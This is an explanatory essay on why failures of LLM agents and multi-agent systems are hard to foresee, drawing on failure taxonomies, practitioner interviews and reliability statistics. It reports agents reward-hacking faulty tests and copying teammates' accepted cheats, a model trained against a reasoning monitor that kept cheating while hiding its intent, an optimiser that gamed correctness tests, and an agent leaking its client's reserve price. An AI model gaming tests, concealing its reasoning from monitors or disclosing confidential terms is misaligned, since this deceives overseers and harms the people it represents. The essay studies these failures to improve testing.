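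According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), the collection has since grown to more than 1,600 traces. At 15,000 lines each, that would be 24 million lines to read, so it helps to have a language model label the traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that MAST's automatic annotator matched the experts with 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The kappa is lower because it corrects for matches made by luck, which happen often, for example when an annotator marks a rare failure as absent.

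*Ask Your Advisor* applies MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, with 87.5 per cent exact agreement on the main label. On software tasks, when the agent did not choose when to consult, many of the failures came from it ignoring the advice. MAST already had a name and a definition for this failure, so other researchers can look for it in their own systems. The comparison needs some care, because the failure cannot occur in an agent that never asks for advice.

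Other people have found MAST's categories harder to apply. It is often easier to say where a run went wrong than to choose one reason for it. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, condensed the categories into four and had three annotators label 536 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.62 on the main category and 0.81 on the type of step where the trouble started. A fourth annotator reviewed every case, and in about a fifth of them the final set of categories differed from the combined labels of the first three. *MAESTRO* (2026) warns that language models used as judges may also disagree about detailed causes, even when given the same failures and definitions.

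A designer can use the three groups without settling such disputes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as three places to put checks: the specification, the handoffs between agents and the criteria for finishing. The 14 modes are less helpful before a system exists. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that a practitioner who has only the design cannot tell from MAST which modes the system is most likely to show. They tried to make similar predictions themselves, but about the accuracy of agents' forecasts rather than MAST's modes. They arranged the same model in five ways, had each arrangement forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, and predicted how the errors would differ. Three of the five predictions held, but the sample was too small to distinguish most of the arrangements.

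### What a typical taxonomy leaves out

A team that adopts a published taxonomy also adopts its gaps. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to measure these gaps in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, collects risks from other people's taxonomies and sorts them into seven domains with 24 subdomains, such as privacy, fraud and overreliance on AI. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

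The frameworks cover eight of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range from one to 20. The researchers excluded documents that covered only one category of risk, so most of these frameworks were probably meant to be broad. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks cover the risks of several AI systems interacting, which is the subject of MAST.

In 2024, MIT CSAIL reported that the average framework mentioned 34 per cent of the 23 subdomains then defined, and the most comprehensive mentioned 70 per cent. The best coverage has since risen to 83 per cent, while the average is still about a third. The average includes older frameworks, so it would change slowly even if newer ones were more comprehensive. The list of risks has certainly grown. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories in a single release.

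Covering only eight of the 24 subdomains is less of a problem for a particular product, because some of them won't apply to it. The shop with the refund agent can skip weapons development and the welfare of AI systems. But a few of the other subdomains would be useful to it. For example, "Overreliance and unsafe use" might prompt someone to ask whether the manager will stop reading the evening report after a month without problems. Neither the grid nor the FMEA table includes that failure.

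Slattery and colleagues recommend using their repository's 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. They also point out that the same word can mean different things in different taxonomies. "Privacy" can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, so a team could tick the box after considering only one of them. The repository's categories may have the same problem, since nobody has formally tested whether outsiders can use them to sort new risks reliably. The repository also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so a team can use it to identify risks but not to decide which to fix first.

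### Do categories save effort?

There is little direct evidence that categories of failure make hardening more systematic. Microsoft's use of the 2019 taxonomy shows that a large company found it worthwhile, but Siva Kumar and colleagues don't report how many failures it prevented or how many hours it saved. Categories may even make failures outside the list easier to overlook, because experiments with fault trees suggest that people shown an incomplete list tend not to notice what is missing.

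Luan and colleagues came closest to testing this. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems, which produced the 536 failed runs. Each of their four categories has its own repair instruction. For example, the instruction for an agent that keeps repeating itself describes the repetition and the unfinished goal, then requests an action that makes progress. During a run, a set of rules and a language model check for symptoms of the four categories. When they detect one, the software restores the run to that point, adds the matching instruction and lets the agents continue.

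This method repaired 108 of the 536 failures, or 20.15 per cent. Restarting the task up to three times repaired 37. Intervening once at a randomly chosen step, with no information about symptoms, repaired 20.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much the categories themselves contributed. The successful method both chose a better place to intervene and gave better-matched instructions, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the two together. Separating them would require another comparison, in which the agents get a general instruction to reconsider at the same steps. If that worked equally well, the categories would have helped only in finding the step. General feedback did badly in the experiment, repairing no more than 23 failures, but it came with a complete restart and did not point to a particular step.

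The experiment is also about repairing a run that has already gone wrong. Categories could save more effort at the design stage, where one change can prevent a failure in every later run. They could also save less, because designers do not yet know which failures will happen and may spend time on kinds of failure that never matter.

### Broad categories and fine ones

A team could replace the four columns of the refund grid with the 14 modes of MAST. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, provide the best figures on what such a choice gains and loses. They studied systems in which several agents debate a question for several rounds before answering. Using language models for most of the sorting, they built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. It has six broad categories, 24 narrower ones, and 11 more under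 some of those.

Three annotators then reviewed each of 200 failed debates to check the taxonomy. They first described what had gone wrong in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy. The researchers could place 98.1 per cent of these errors in a broad category and 93.4 per cent in a fine one. Next, the annotators saw the taxonomy and chose labels from it. Their agreement, measured as the number of labels two annotators shared divided by the number that either used, was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the fine ones.

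The fine categories missed 6.6 per cent of the errors, more than three times the 1.9 per cent that the broad ones missed. The size of this gap is more informative than its direction, because any error that fits a fine category also fits the broad one above it. Both shares are small, but the 200 debates were of the same kind as those used to build the taxonomy, so coverage might be much worse for a different sort of system.

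Broad categories can cover so many failures that they are of little use in diagnosing any one of them. Agents failed to recover from an earlier error in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates, so an engineer learns almost nothing from hearing that a failed debate had a recovery failure. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended in the right answer. Recovery failures were 2.6 times as common in the failed debates as in the successful ones, while "persistent wrong framing", a fine category in which the agents stick to a mistaken reading of the question, was 7.5 times as common. Persistent wrong framing is therefore a much better sign that something has gone seriously wrong, and it suggests a remedy of making the agents reconsider the question.

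Fine-grained categories matter most when failures in the same broad group need different fixes. For example, agents may agree too early, or their majority may swing back and forth between answers. Both are consensus problems, but Pitre and colleagues recommend checking the evidence in the first case and resolving the conflicting answers in the second. The advice is sensible, but they did not test whether following it reduces failures.

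One change, letting the agents retrieve documents, did have a large effect. Failures fell from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that require combining several facts, and two different categories of failure, premature agreement and wrong framing, both became less common. An engineer who responded to "consensus failure" by redesigning the voting rules might therefore have missed the better fix of giving the agents access to documents.

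Fine-grained categories also go out of date sooner. MAST covers agents that work for the same user and share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which the agents represent different people or companies, such as a buyer and a seller. The study found 20 failure modes, seven of which have no counterpart in MAST. In one of these, an agent reports that a document "was not provided" when another agent has it and nobody asked for it. Three of MAST's modes, including the loss of conversation history, do not occur when each agent keeps its own records.

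MAST classifies withholding information as a failure, but an agent that negotiates for a seller is often supposed to withhold it. In one of the lease negotiations, the seller's agent confirmed the agreed terms in a message that also revealed its client's lowest acceptable price, $350,000, which it had been instructed not to disclose. The final agreement still passed every check. A team that used MAST to test for withholding would have been looking for the opposite of the actual failure.

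The broad idea of verification still applied in the new setting. All four verification failures that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe have a counterpart in MAST. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the software connecting the agents has to do the checking, a single change that would address many kinds of false claim.

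More detail also takes more time. At five minutes a cell, the refund grid's 16 cells take 80 minutes. With MAST's 14 modes as columns, the grid would have 56 cells and take nearly five hours. With the 20 modes of Shekkizhar and colleagues, it would have 80 cells and take nearly seven. Many of the extra cells would be empty, because some modes, such as ignoring another agent's input, can't occur in a system with only one agent.

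It therefore makes sense to start with broad categories and divide one only when it fills up. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy in much this way, subdividing any category that held more than 600 distinct descriptions of errors. After a few weeks of testing, once the shop knows whether the agent mostly misreads dates or mostly gives in to sad stories, it might split "model's own mistake". The split would be useful because ordinary code can check a date but not judge a story. Pitre and colleagues also set aside descriptions that fitted no category and later searched them for new ones. The shop could do the same with its failures, and add a column to the grid when several of those set aside look alike.

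## What practitioners say about the difficulty

In interviews, people who look for failures in machine learning systems complain that failures are hard to foresee, and also that they lack the time to look for them and the authority to fix them. For example, a shop can fill in a grid of refund failures in an afternoon, but someone has to be free to do it, and someone must then have the authority to change the payment service.

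### Four obstacles at six companies

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies, four of them large multinationals, between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. All of them dealt with social and ethical risks, the study's term for harm to users, society or the environment.

Many of the practitioners' complaints were about incentives. Companies judge product teams by what they launch and research teams by what they publish, so both see a risk review as a delay. Practitioners at four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but teams use them inconsistently where they are optional. Responsibility was often unclear too. One product manager asked whether the research team or the managers of the products that rely on a test dataset should check that it is representative.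 The people who find a problem may also have no power to order a fix.

Practitioners also described being short of time and data. A research manager had a month to build a dataset for testing a product against hostile inputs, which meant trying to think of every keyword that might cause trouble. The dataset was therefore limited to what a few people could think of that month. A research scientist said that some fixes need detailed data about particular social groups, and that the people who collected the existing datasets had not anticipated this need when deciding what to collect.

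Interviewees also worried about who takes part. An AI ethicist said their team had varied backgrounds but was still "imposing an American lens" on products for the whole world. A product manager said the people with the right expertise are usually outside the team, so someone has to find them and explain the project before they can help.

The remaining obstacle was uncertainty about new technology. One research scientist said nobody could tell whether some risks were "10% likely, 90% likely", which makes it hard to fill in FMEA's likelihood column. Another found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which is the second step of STPA.

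### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

Rismani and colleagues then introduced both procedures, illustrating FMEA with a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique. They spent about five minutes explaining each one and ten minutes discussing it. None of the interviewees had expertise in safety engineering.

Most first impressions were favourable. Interviewees strongly agreed that the procedures would give structure to work they were doing by loosely organised brainstorming. Some already did something like FMEA. Interviewees liked STPA because it starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and because it shows several places where a designer could intervene.

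Interviewees also objected that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model, so an analyst could complete the table while knowing little about the users. They said its first step, listing functions, suits a food-tracking app better than the model inside it, because a large model's functions have no clear boundaries. They could easily give examples of failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds unfavourably to postcodes in poorer areas, but doubted that they could name them all. An ethicist objected that STPA's control loops represent social relationships too crudely. Several people asked how either procedure would work for a language model with no defined use.

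A product manager said that the procedures were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person. STPA seemed to need more training than FMEA, and people wanted evidence that it worked before investing in it. These reactions are evidence about whether the procedures would fit into a working week, but fifteen minutes is too short to learn whether the procedures would find more failures.

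### Important, but seldom done

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American institutions for *That's important, but*. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of research, but none did so proactively. They typically waited until a grant application, an ethics form or a conference required it. Ten said they spent too little time on this, and four said they spent none.

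Of the 20 researchers, 18 had already experienced unintended consequences of their own work, so they had reason to start trying to anticipate them. One group released a demonstration expecting few people to try it, and the public sent it more than a million inputs meant to make it fail. Many of the researchers said the pressure to publish quickly kept them from considering consequences in advance. Some relied on their university's ethics board, although US rules bar these boards from considering a project's effects on society at large. Others thought that research meant to do good needed less scrutiny.

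Several practitioners said that anticipating consequences was very hard. They may be right, but none of them had routinely tried to do it, and none reported using existing brainstorming tools. They know more about the pressure to publish than about how much they could anticipate if they tried seriously.

*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) is an interview study about hazard analysis. The researchers approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and eight took part. Two wanted to see the questions first. The researchers suspect that the subject is sensitive because admitting to knowledge of a risk can create legal liability. Interviewees described the same fear inside organisations, and said that some avoid looking for hazards so that they can't be blamed later. One interviewee's former employer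 instead paid a bonus to anyone who reported a possible failure that later happened.

Martelaro and colleagues conclude that teams make little use of formal procedures mainly because the procedures do not suit them. Rismani and colleagues put more weight on organisational problems, which they expect to persist whichever procedure a company picks. One interviewee had developed a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which valued the thinking it prompted but found it too complicated for the schedule. This case fits both views, because the company could have simplified the method or allowed more time.

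*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024) gives examples of organisational failure. It draws on interviews, held in the summer of 2023, with 25 researchers who had experience at 12 technology companies. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm had thought about how people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but kept quiet because the manager was excited about the project. In another case, a team was uncomfortable about releasing a computer vision algorithm that recognised only two genders, but the product manager pressed them to do it quickly. People had foreseen the problem in both cases, so a better list of failure modes would have made little difference unless it also gave them a way to object.

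Some of the 25 had the opposite difficulty. One researcher could not assess the effects of their work because confidentiality agreements between teams kept them from learning whether a product would use it. Many thought product teams should assess the effects, since those teams decide what happens to the research.

### Whether the obstacles have changed

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. Twenty-two of them said that protective measures increased engineering costs. Fifteen described risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as someone else's responsibility, and nine mentioned time pressure. These figures count only the developers who raised each topic, so the 26 who didn't mention time pressure may have felt it too.

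The complaints about time and ownership closely resemble those from 2022. IBM had an AI ethics board and software for managing AI risks, yet one developer said there were "zero resources available" for learning about the risks of agents. The study did not check how well IBM's existing arrangements covered agents, but evidently not every developer got help from the board.

Missing perspectives are still a problem, though the developers did not describe it that way. They concentrated on risks close to the product, such as wrong answers, failed actions and leaks of company or customer data, and paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy more broadly. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the main concerns about AI.

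Agents have also brought new difficulties. Thirteen developers said the field was too new to have mature controls, and 17 worried that their existing controls were inconsistent. Many of these controls are themselves language models, which can also make mistakes, and one developer called such a check "another point of failure".

The developers completed a bow-tie diagram as part of an interview lasting about an hour, which suggests that a simple structured method need not take long to learn. The diagram places a risk in the middle, its causes and preventive controls on one side, and its consequences and protective controls on the other. Each developer chose a risk that their team had already tried to reduce, so the exercise did not test whether the diagram helps people find new risks.

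Comparing the two studies gives only a rough measure of change. Most of the interviewees in 2022 were specialists in responsible AI, while those in 2026 were developers at one company, so some of the differences between the studies may come from the interviewees' jobs.

Similar obstacles appear outside North America. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The study found that organisational resistance and inertia made red teaming less effective, and that some subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release.

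Published documents support part of what the interviewees say. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models. It found that reporting on social impacts was sparse, and declining for bias and environmental effects. Developers said in interviews that they give this reporting low priority unless the disclosures help with adoption or legal compliance. A company can run a test without publishing it, so the reports are better evidence of what developers choose to disclose than of what they know.

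### Staff at the frontier companies

There is much less direct evidence from the companies that build the most advanced models. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report in which workers at leading AI companies expressed serious concern about the safety of their work. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of such companies have since signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. This suggests that many of them doubt that companies can slow down alone. But the signers are self-selected, so their views may not be typical, and a signature does not show which part of failure forecasting the signer finds hard.

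More formal studies have focused on topics other than the difficulty of forecasting failures. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with research scientists, including seven who then worked at frontier companies and four who had left one, but it is about the automation of AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes nine questions for companies about safety practices, frameworks and teams. The companies' official answers may differ from what their engineers would say in private.

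According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the tests could no longer measure its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The survey was about what the model could do, which is only part of forecasting how it might fail.

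### What money and authority could fix

If a company gave its analysts a large budget and the power to stop a launch, many of the complaints would disappear, but part of each obstacle would remain.

| Obstacle | What the company could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives and responsibility | Reward people for finding risks, and name an owner for each one | Rivals may still launch first |
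| Time and data | Pay for longer tests and new data | Nobody has data on users' behaviour after release |
| Missing perspectives | Pay users and outside experts to take part | With a general-purpose model, it may be unclear whom to invite |
| Uncertainty about new technology | Release in stages and watch what happens | Some failures may appear only at full scale |

The refund agent's owner could give the team a week to study old emails and permission to change the payment service, which would expose many ordinary mistakes. But customers wrote those emails to a human clerk, and some may behave differently once they know that software decides. If one of them finds a phrase that reliably gets a refund and posts it online, the team could not have foreseen it from the old emails.

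The same complaint can stem from a practical obstacle or from the nature of the task. Two of the developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had trouble testing their agents against correct answers. One could not get enough examples from the client, a problem that a better contract might solve. The other was building an agent for legal and compliance work and said there was "almost no way" to call an output correct or incorrect. Paying for more lawyers' opinions might not solve that problem, because the lawyers might disagree.

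The organisational obstacles deserve attention first, partly because they make the others hard to measure. If a team has had only a month to look for failures, nobody can tell how many it would have found in a year. The interviews are therefore good evidence that organisations waste some of their ability to foresee failures, but weaker evidence of how much they could foresee. Interviews also can't establish whether any list of failures could be complete, because that is a theoretical question.

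### How far the experts agree

The six main interview studies, by Rismani, Do, Martelaro, Deng, Ren, Lee and their colleagues, cover 135 interviewees, though some people may have taken part in more than one. Researchers found many of them through contacts and referrals, and several studies recruited people because they already worked on risk, so the sample was not random. Martelaro and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were probably inclined to care about hazards. Do and colleagues instead chose people for their applied research, which makes those interviewees' unanimous view that consequences matter a little more persuasive, although it is easy to tell an interviewer that ethics is important.

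People may also describe their work as more careful than it is. To limit this, the interviewers for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) read participants' published papers and datasets before speaking to them. People may also misunderstand the question. In the study by Deng and colleagues, 23 of the 25 researchers confused the ethics of doing research, such as protecting participants' privacy, with the harm that its results might later cause. If a questionnaire asked such people whether they considered harm, many could honestly answer yes while thinking of participants' consent.

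Larger surveys show strong agreement on some questions and little on others. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, cited by Ren and colleagues, 98 per cent of leading experts on artificial general intelligence agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model. This result doesn't show how well companies could assess those risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 broad risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own over several rounds. It counted a rating as a consensus if 90 per cent of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. When the experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, they reached consensus on 81 per cent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but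 only 14 per cent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

The experts agreed much less about which risks worried them most. Each named three top concerns, and the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5 per cent. The rankings also depended on how the question was asked. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by estimated severity, perhaps partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field.

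The practitioners in these studies broadly agree that looking for failures is worthwhile and that their organisations make it hard. The samples cannot show what share of all practitioners would say the same, or that experts agree on how difficult forecasting would be for a team with enough time and authority.

Most of the recorded dissent is about whether a particular person or project needs to do this work. One of the IBM developers was less worried about agents inventing calls to other software, because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". Some industry researchers in the study by Deng and colleagues considered impact assessment unnecessary in their fields. A computational biologist could think of only one danger, that somebody might use the research to build a biological weapon, and expected the government to notice. A researcher at a financial technology company trusted regulation,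 security engineers and lawyers to prevent harm. Both then worked through a draft assessment form with the interviewers, thought of ways people could accidentally misuse the research, and agreed that writing these down was worthwhile after all.

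## Why no list of failures can be shown to be complete

Even with unlimited time and full authority, a company's analysts could not show that their list of failures was complete. To do so, they would have to rule out every failure not on the list, including those that depend on something nobody has considered.

An engineer can sometimes check every possible input. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, which has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and one right answer for each. Checking them all would rule out only errors in arithmetic, so the circuit could still overheat or run too slowly.

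Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that a list of failures is complete for a system that works among people in changing conditions. A proof that such a system is safe relies on a description of its surroundings, and the proof can't show that the description includes everything important. Engineers can add detail, but the same doubt applies to the longer description. Several more specific arguments support the same conclusion, though some prove less than they seem to.

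### Failures that people recognise only on sight

A team can't list the ways a system might fail without knowing what counts as a failure, and people often learn what counts by watching the system work. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimiser that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves data under a name and returns it on request. The optimiser's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not save the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them when asked. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its users put in it, because that seemed too obvious to mention.

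*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) recorded something similar among nine practitioners who were writing automatic checks for a language model meant to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five of the nine wanted new criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

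Looking at outputs can also narrow a list. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people mentioned some concerns less often once they reviewed real outputs, perhaps because the examples drew their attention elsewhere. A team would therefore do well to write one list before seeing any outputs and another afterwards, and keep both.

One could also try to detect gaps in the instructions automatically, by giving a model the same task several times and checking whether its answers differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. In one set of tasks, for between half and three-quarters of the incomplete descriptions, the model wrote ten programs that the researchers could not tell apart by their behaviour. The model had made the same guess each time, so agreement among its answers did not mean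 the instructions were complete.

It is easier to specify in advance what counts as a failure for a train door than for an AI agent that writes a shop's refund emails. The shop's staff may not know what they think of a sarcastic email until the agent sends one.

### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a test can leave important behaviour undetermined. Their example is a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious.

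Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 a day. A β of 0.7 with a D of 2 fits this rate (0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2), and so does a β of 0.25 with a D of 20 (0.25 − 1/20 = 0.2). Infections peak at about 5 per cent of the population under the first pair of values and about 48 per cent under the second, and nobody can tell from the early case counts which to expect.

Large models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test, their average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's score on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its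 score on the pixelated images.

Later studies have found the same pattern elsewhere. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times with different seeds. On recordings like those in the training data, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On another collection of recordings they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst. More training data and more varied data reduced the effect on most measures of fairness between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

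The choice of starting model can also have effects that don't show up in tests on familiar data. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), models trained for one task matched an adapted general-purpose model on familiar kinds of medical images, but the general-purpose model had the higher average score on all eight outside test sets.

Larger models may vary less from seed to seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But the study compared the models' predictions of the next word, and models that agree on most words could still differ in rare and important cases.

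These results are mostly about how often a known failure occurs. A team that thinks of pixelated images can test every new version of its model on them. A complete list is hard to compile because the standard test does not reveal failures under conditions the team has not thought of, and a retrained model may handle those conditions differently from the last one.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

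Suppose one of the shop's agents can change the bank details on a customer's account, and another can send refunds to whatever details are on file. Neither can pay a thief without the other. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden outcome may be able to reach it together, if it requires an ability from each.

The proof shows that this can happen but does not estimate how often. Spera, who works for a company that has applied for a patent on the methods, also examined 900 recorded tasks in which software used several tools. In 42.6 per cent of them, some step needed two or more things to be in place at once. Such steps make dangerous combinations possible, but most are presumably harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before sending an itinerary.

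If a team knows every ability its agents have and what each combination makes possible, a program can quickly work out everything the agents could do together. Without that knowledge, the team has to test combinations. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to an established method of testing combinations for faults that appear only under particular settings. A team could test all 190 pairs of twenty components, but the same components form more than a million combinations when groups of any size are counted.

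Agents can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI coding agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their work, which marked any program that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

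Some of this difference may come from the problems, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead the next to cheat. In another experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. The same model cheated 44 per cent of the time when the record contained no accepted cheats and 96 per cent of the time when it contained one. The effect is still large, but the starting rate is much higher than 4 per cent. The starting rate seems to depend heavily on wording, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be marked as accepted.

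A company that had tested these agents one at a time would have put cheating on its list, because 7 per cent of them cheated, but it would have badly underestimated how common cheating could become in a team. Vaid's study is therefore better evidence that the rates of failures are hard to forecast than that the kinds of failures are. The study covers only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

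*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the arrangement of agents, rather than the size or alignment of the models, determines whether a system is safe. Vaid's results do not support such a strong claim, because one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### People who change what they do

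A list of failures depends on assumptions about the world. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) explains a standard way of writing this in software engineering: D, S ⊨ R. It means that if the assumptions D are true and the software meets its specification S, the system will satisfy the requirements R. If an assumption stops being true, the system can fail even if the software hasn't changed.

Suppose the refund agent asks customers for a photograph of the broken item. This was a reasonable check when faking a photograph took skill. Now a customer can ask an image generator for a picture of a cracked kettle, and the agent, working as designed, will approve the claim.

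Attackers also exploit new kinds of mistakes. Krentsel and colleagues note that coding agents often try to install software packages that do not exist, and that attackers register the invented names in advance so that the agents download their code. This would have been of little use before coding agents started making the mistake. Changes made without malice can also cause failures. In another of their examples, a program passes its tests and works until an update to other software leaves it with too little memory.

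Some questions about the future have no general answer even if the world stays the same. Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. A system could, for example, run some other program and abandon its goal if that program ever finishes. To decide whether this system will keep its goal, the algorithm would have to decide whether the program will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular system will keep its goal, especially if the system is simple.

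A team could therefore write a complete list by luck on the day of release and find it incomplete a month later. Regular reviews help, but they can only cover changes that someone has noticed.

### Fixes that move or hide a failure

Fixing a failure changes the system, so the old list may no longer fit, as with the refund limit that could block return postage.

A fix may also catch a failure without preventing the next one. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them there also cheated. A company that judged the reviewer only by the cheats it caught would have thought it nearly perfect. Deleting rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

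Fixes that train a model to avoid detection are harder to notice. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers trained a model using a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. In October 2026 Google described a similar case, in which a penalty was applied by mistake to a model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced open talk of shortcuts, but that reduction does not show that the model took fewer.

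This doesn't mean that fixes usually fail. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But reported failures can fall either because there are fewer failures or because they have become harder to see, and a team needs an independent check to tell which.

### What a clean set of tests leaves possible

Testing can put a likely upper limit on how common an unseen failure is. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. That rate is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

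If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. A system with that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
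|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 | 99% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 0.005% |

The second row is the size of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests for testing language models. Kaur (2026) discusses it in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which defends such tests against people who consider them nearly worthless. A model that gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests like these would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing all 520. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, because a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would usually pass too.

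The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, they resemble real use, and someone notices every failure. A thousand rewordings of the same ten refund emails are closer to ten independent tests than to a thousand. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about sensors for self-driving cars, where one independent test may be a whole recorded sequence instead of a single frame. The paper calls the resulting number of tests necessary but not sufficient.

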